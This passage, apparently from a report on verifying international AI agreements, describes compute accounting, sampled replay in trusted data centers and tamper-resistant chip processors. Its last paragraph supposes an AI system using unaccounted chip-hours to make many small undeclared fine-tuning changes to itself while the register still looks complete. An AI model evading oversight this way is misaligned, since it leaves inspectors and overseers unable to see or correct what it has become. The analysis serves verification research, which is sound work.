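*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check each other. In one method, compute accounting, a data center keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors confirm parts of the register by rerunning some of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust not to leak it. The country then shows that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. This rerunning is much the same as the sampled replay that Hatta wants, so reproducible training would make the method more precise.

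Scher and Thiergart called a mutually trusted data center "a tall order" and judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Physical inspections could start at once if governments allowed them. Interviews and whistleblower protection have a long record in other fields. Among the newer ideas, Scher and Thiergart were hopeful about attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. They estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test and could then be added to existing chips.

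Compute accounting works better for an agreement about large training runs than for recursive verifiability. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, which provide 240,000 chip-hours a day, and inspectors can account for 235,000. The missing 5,000 a day are far too few to train a secret frontier model, even over several months. But in Xia and colleagues' audit test, fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps took about six minutes. A system could use 5,000 chip-hours to make a great many undeclared changes of that size while the register still looked nearly complete.
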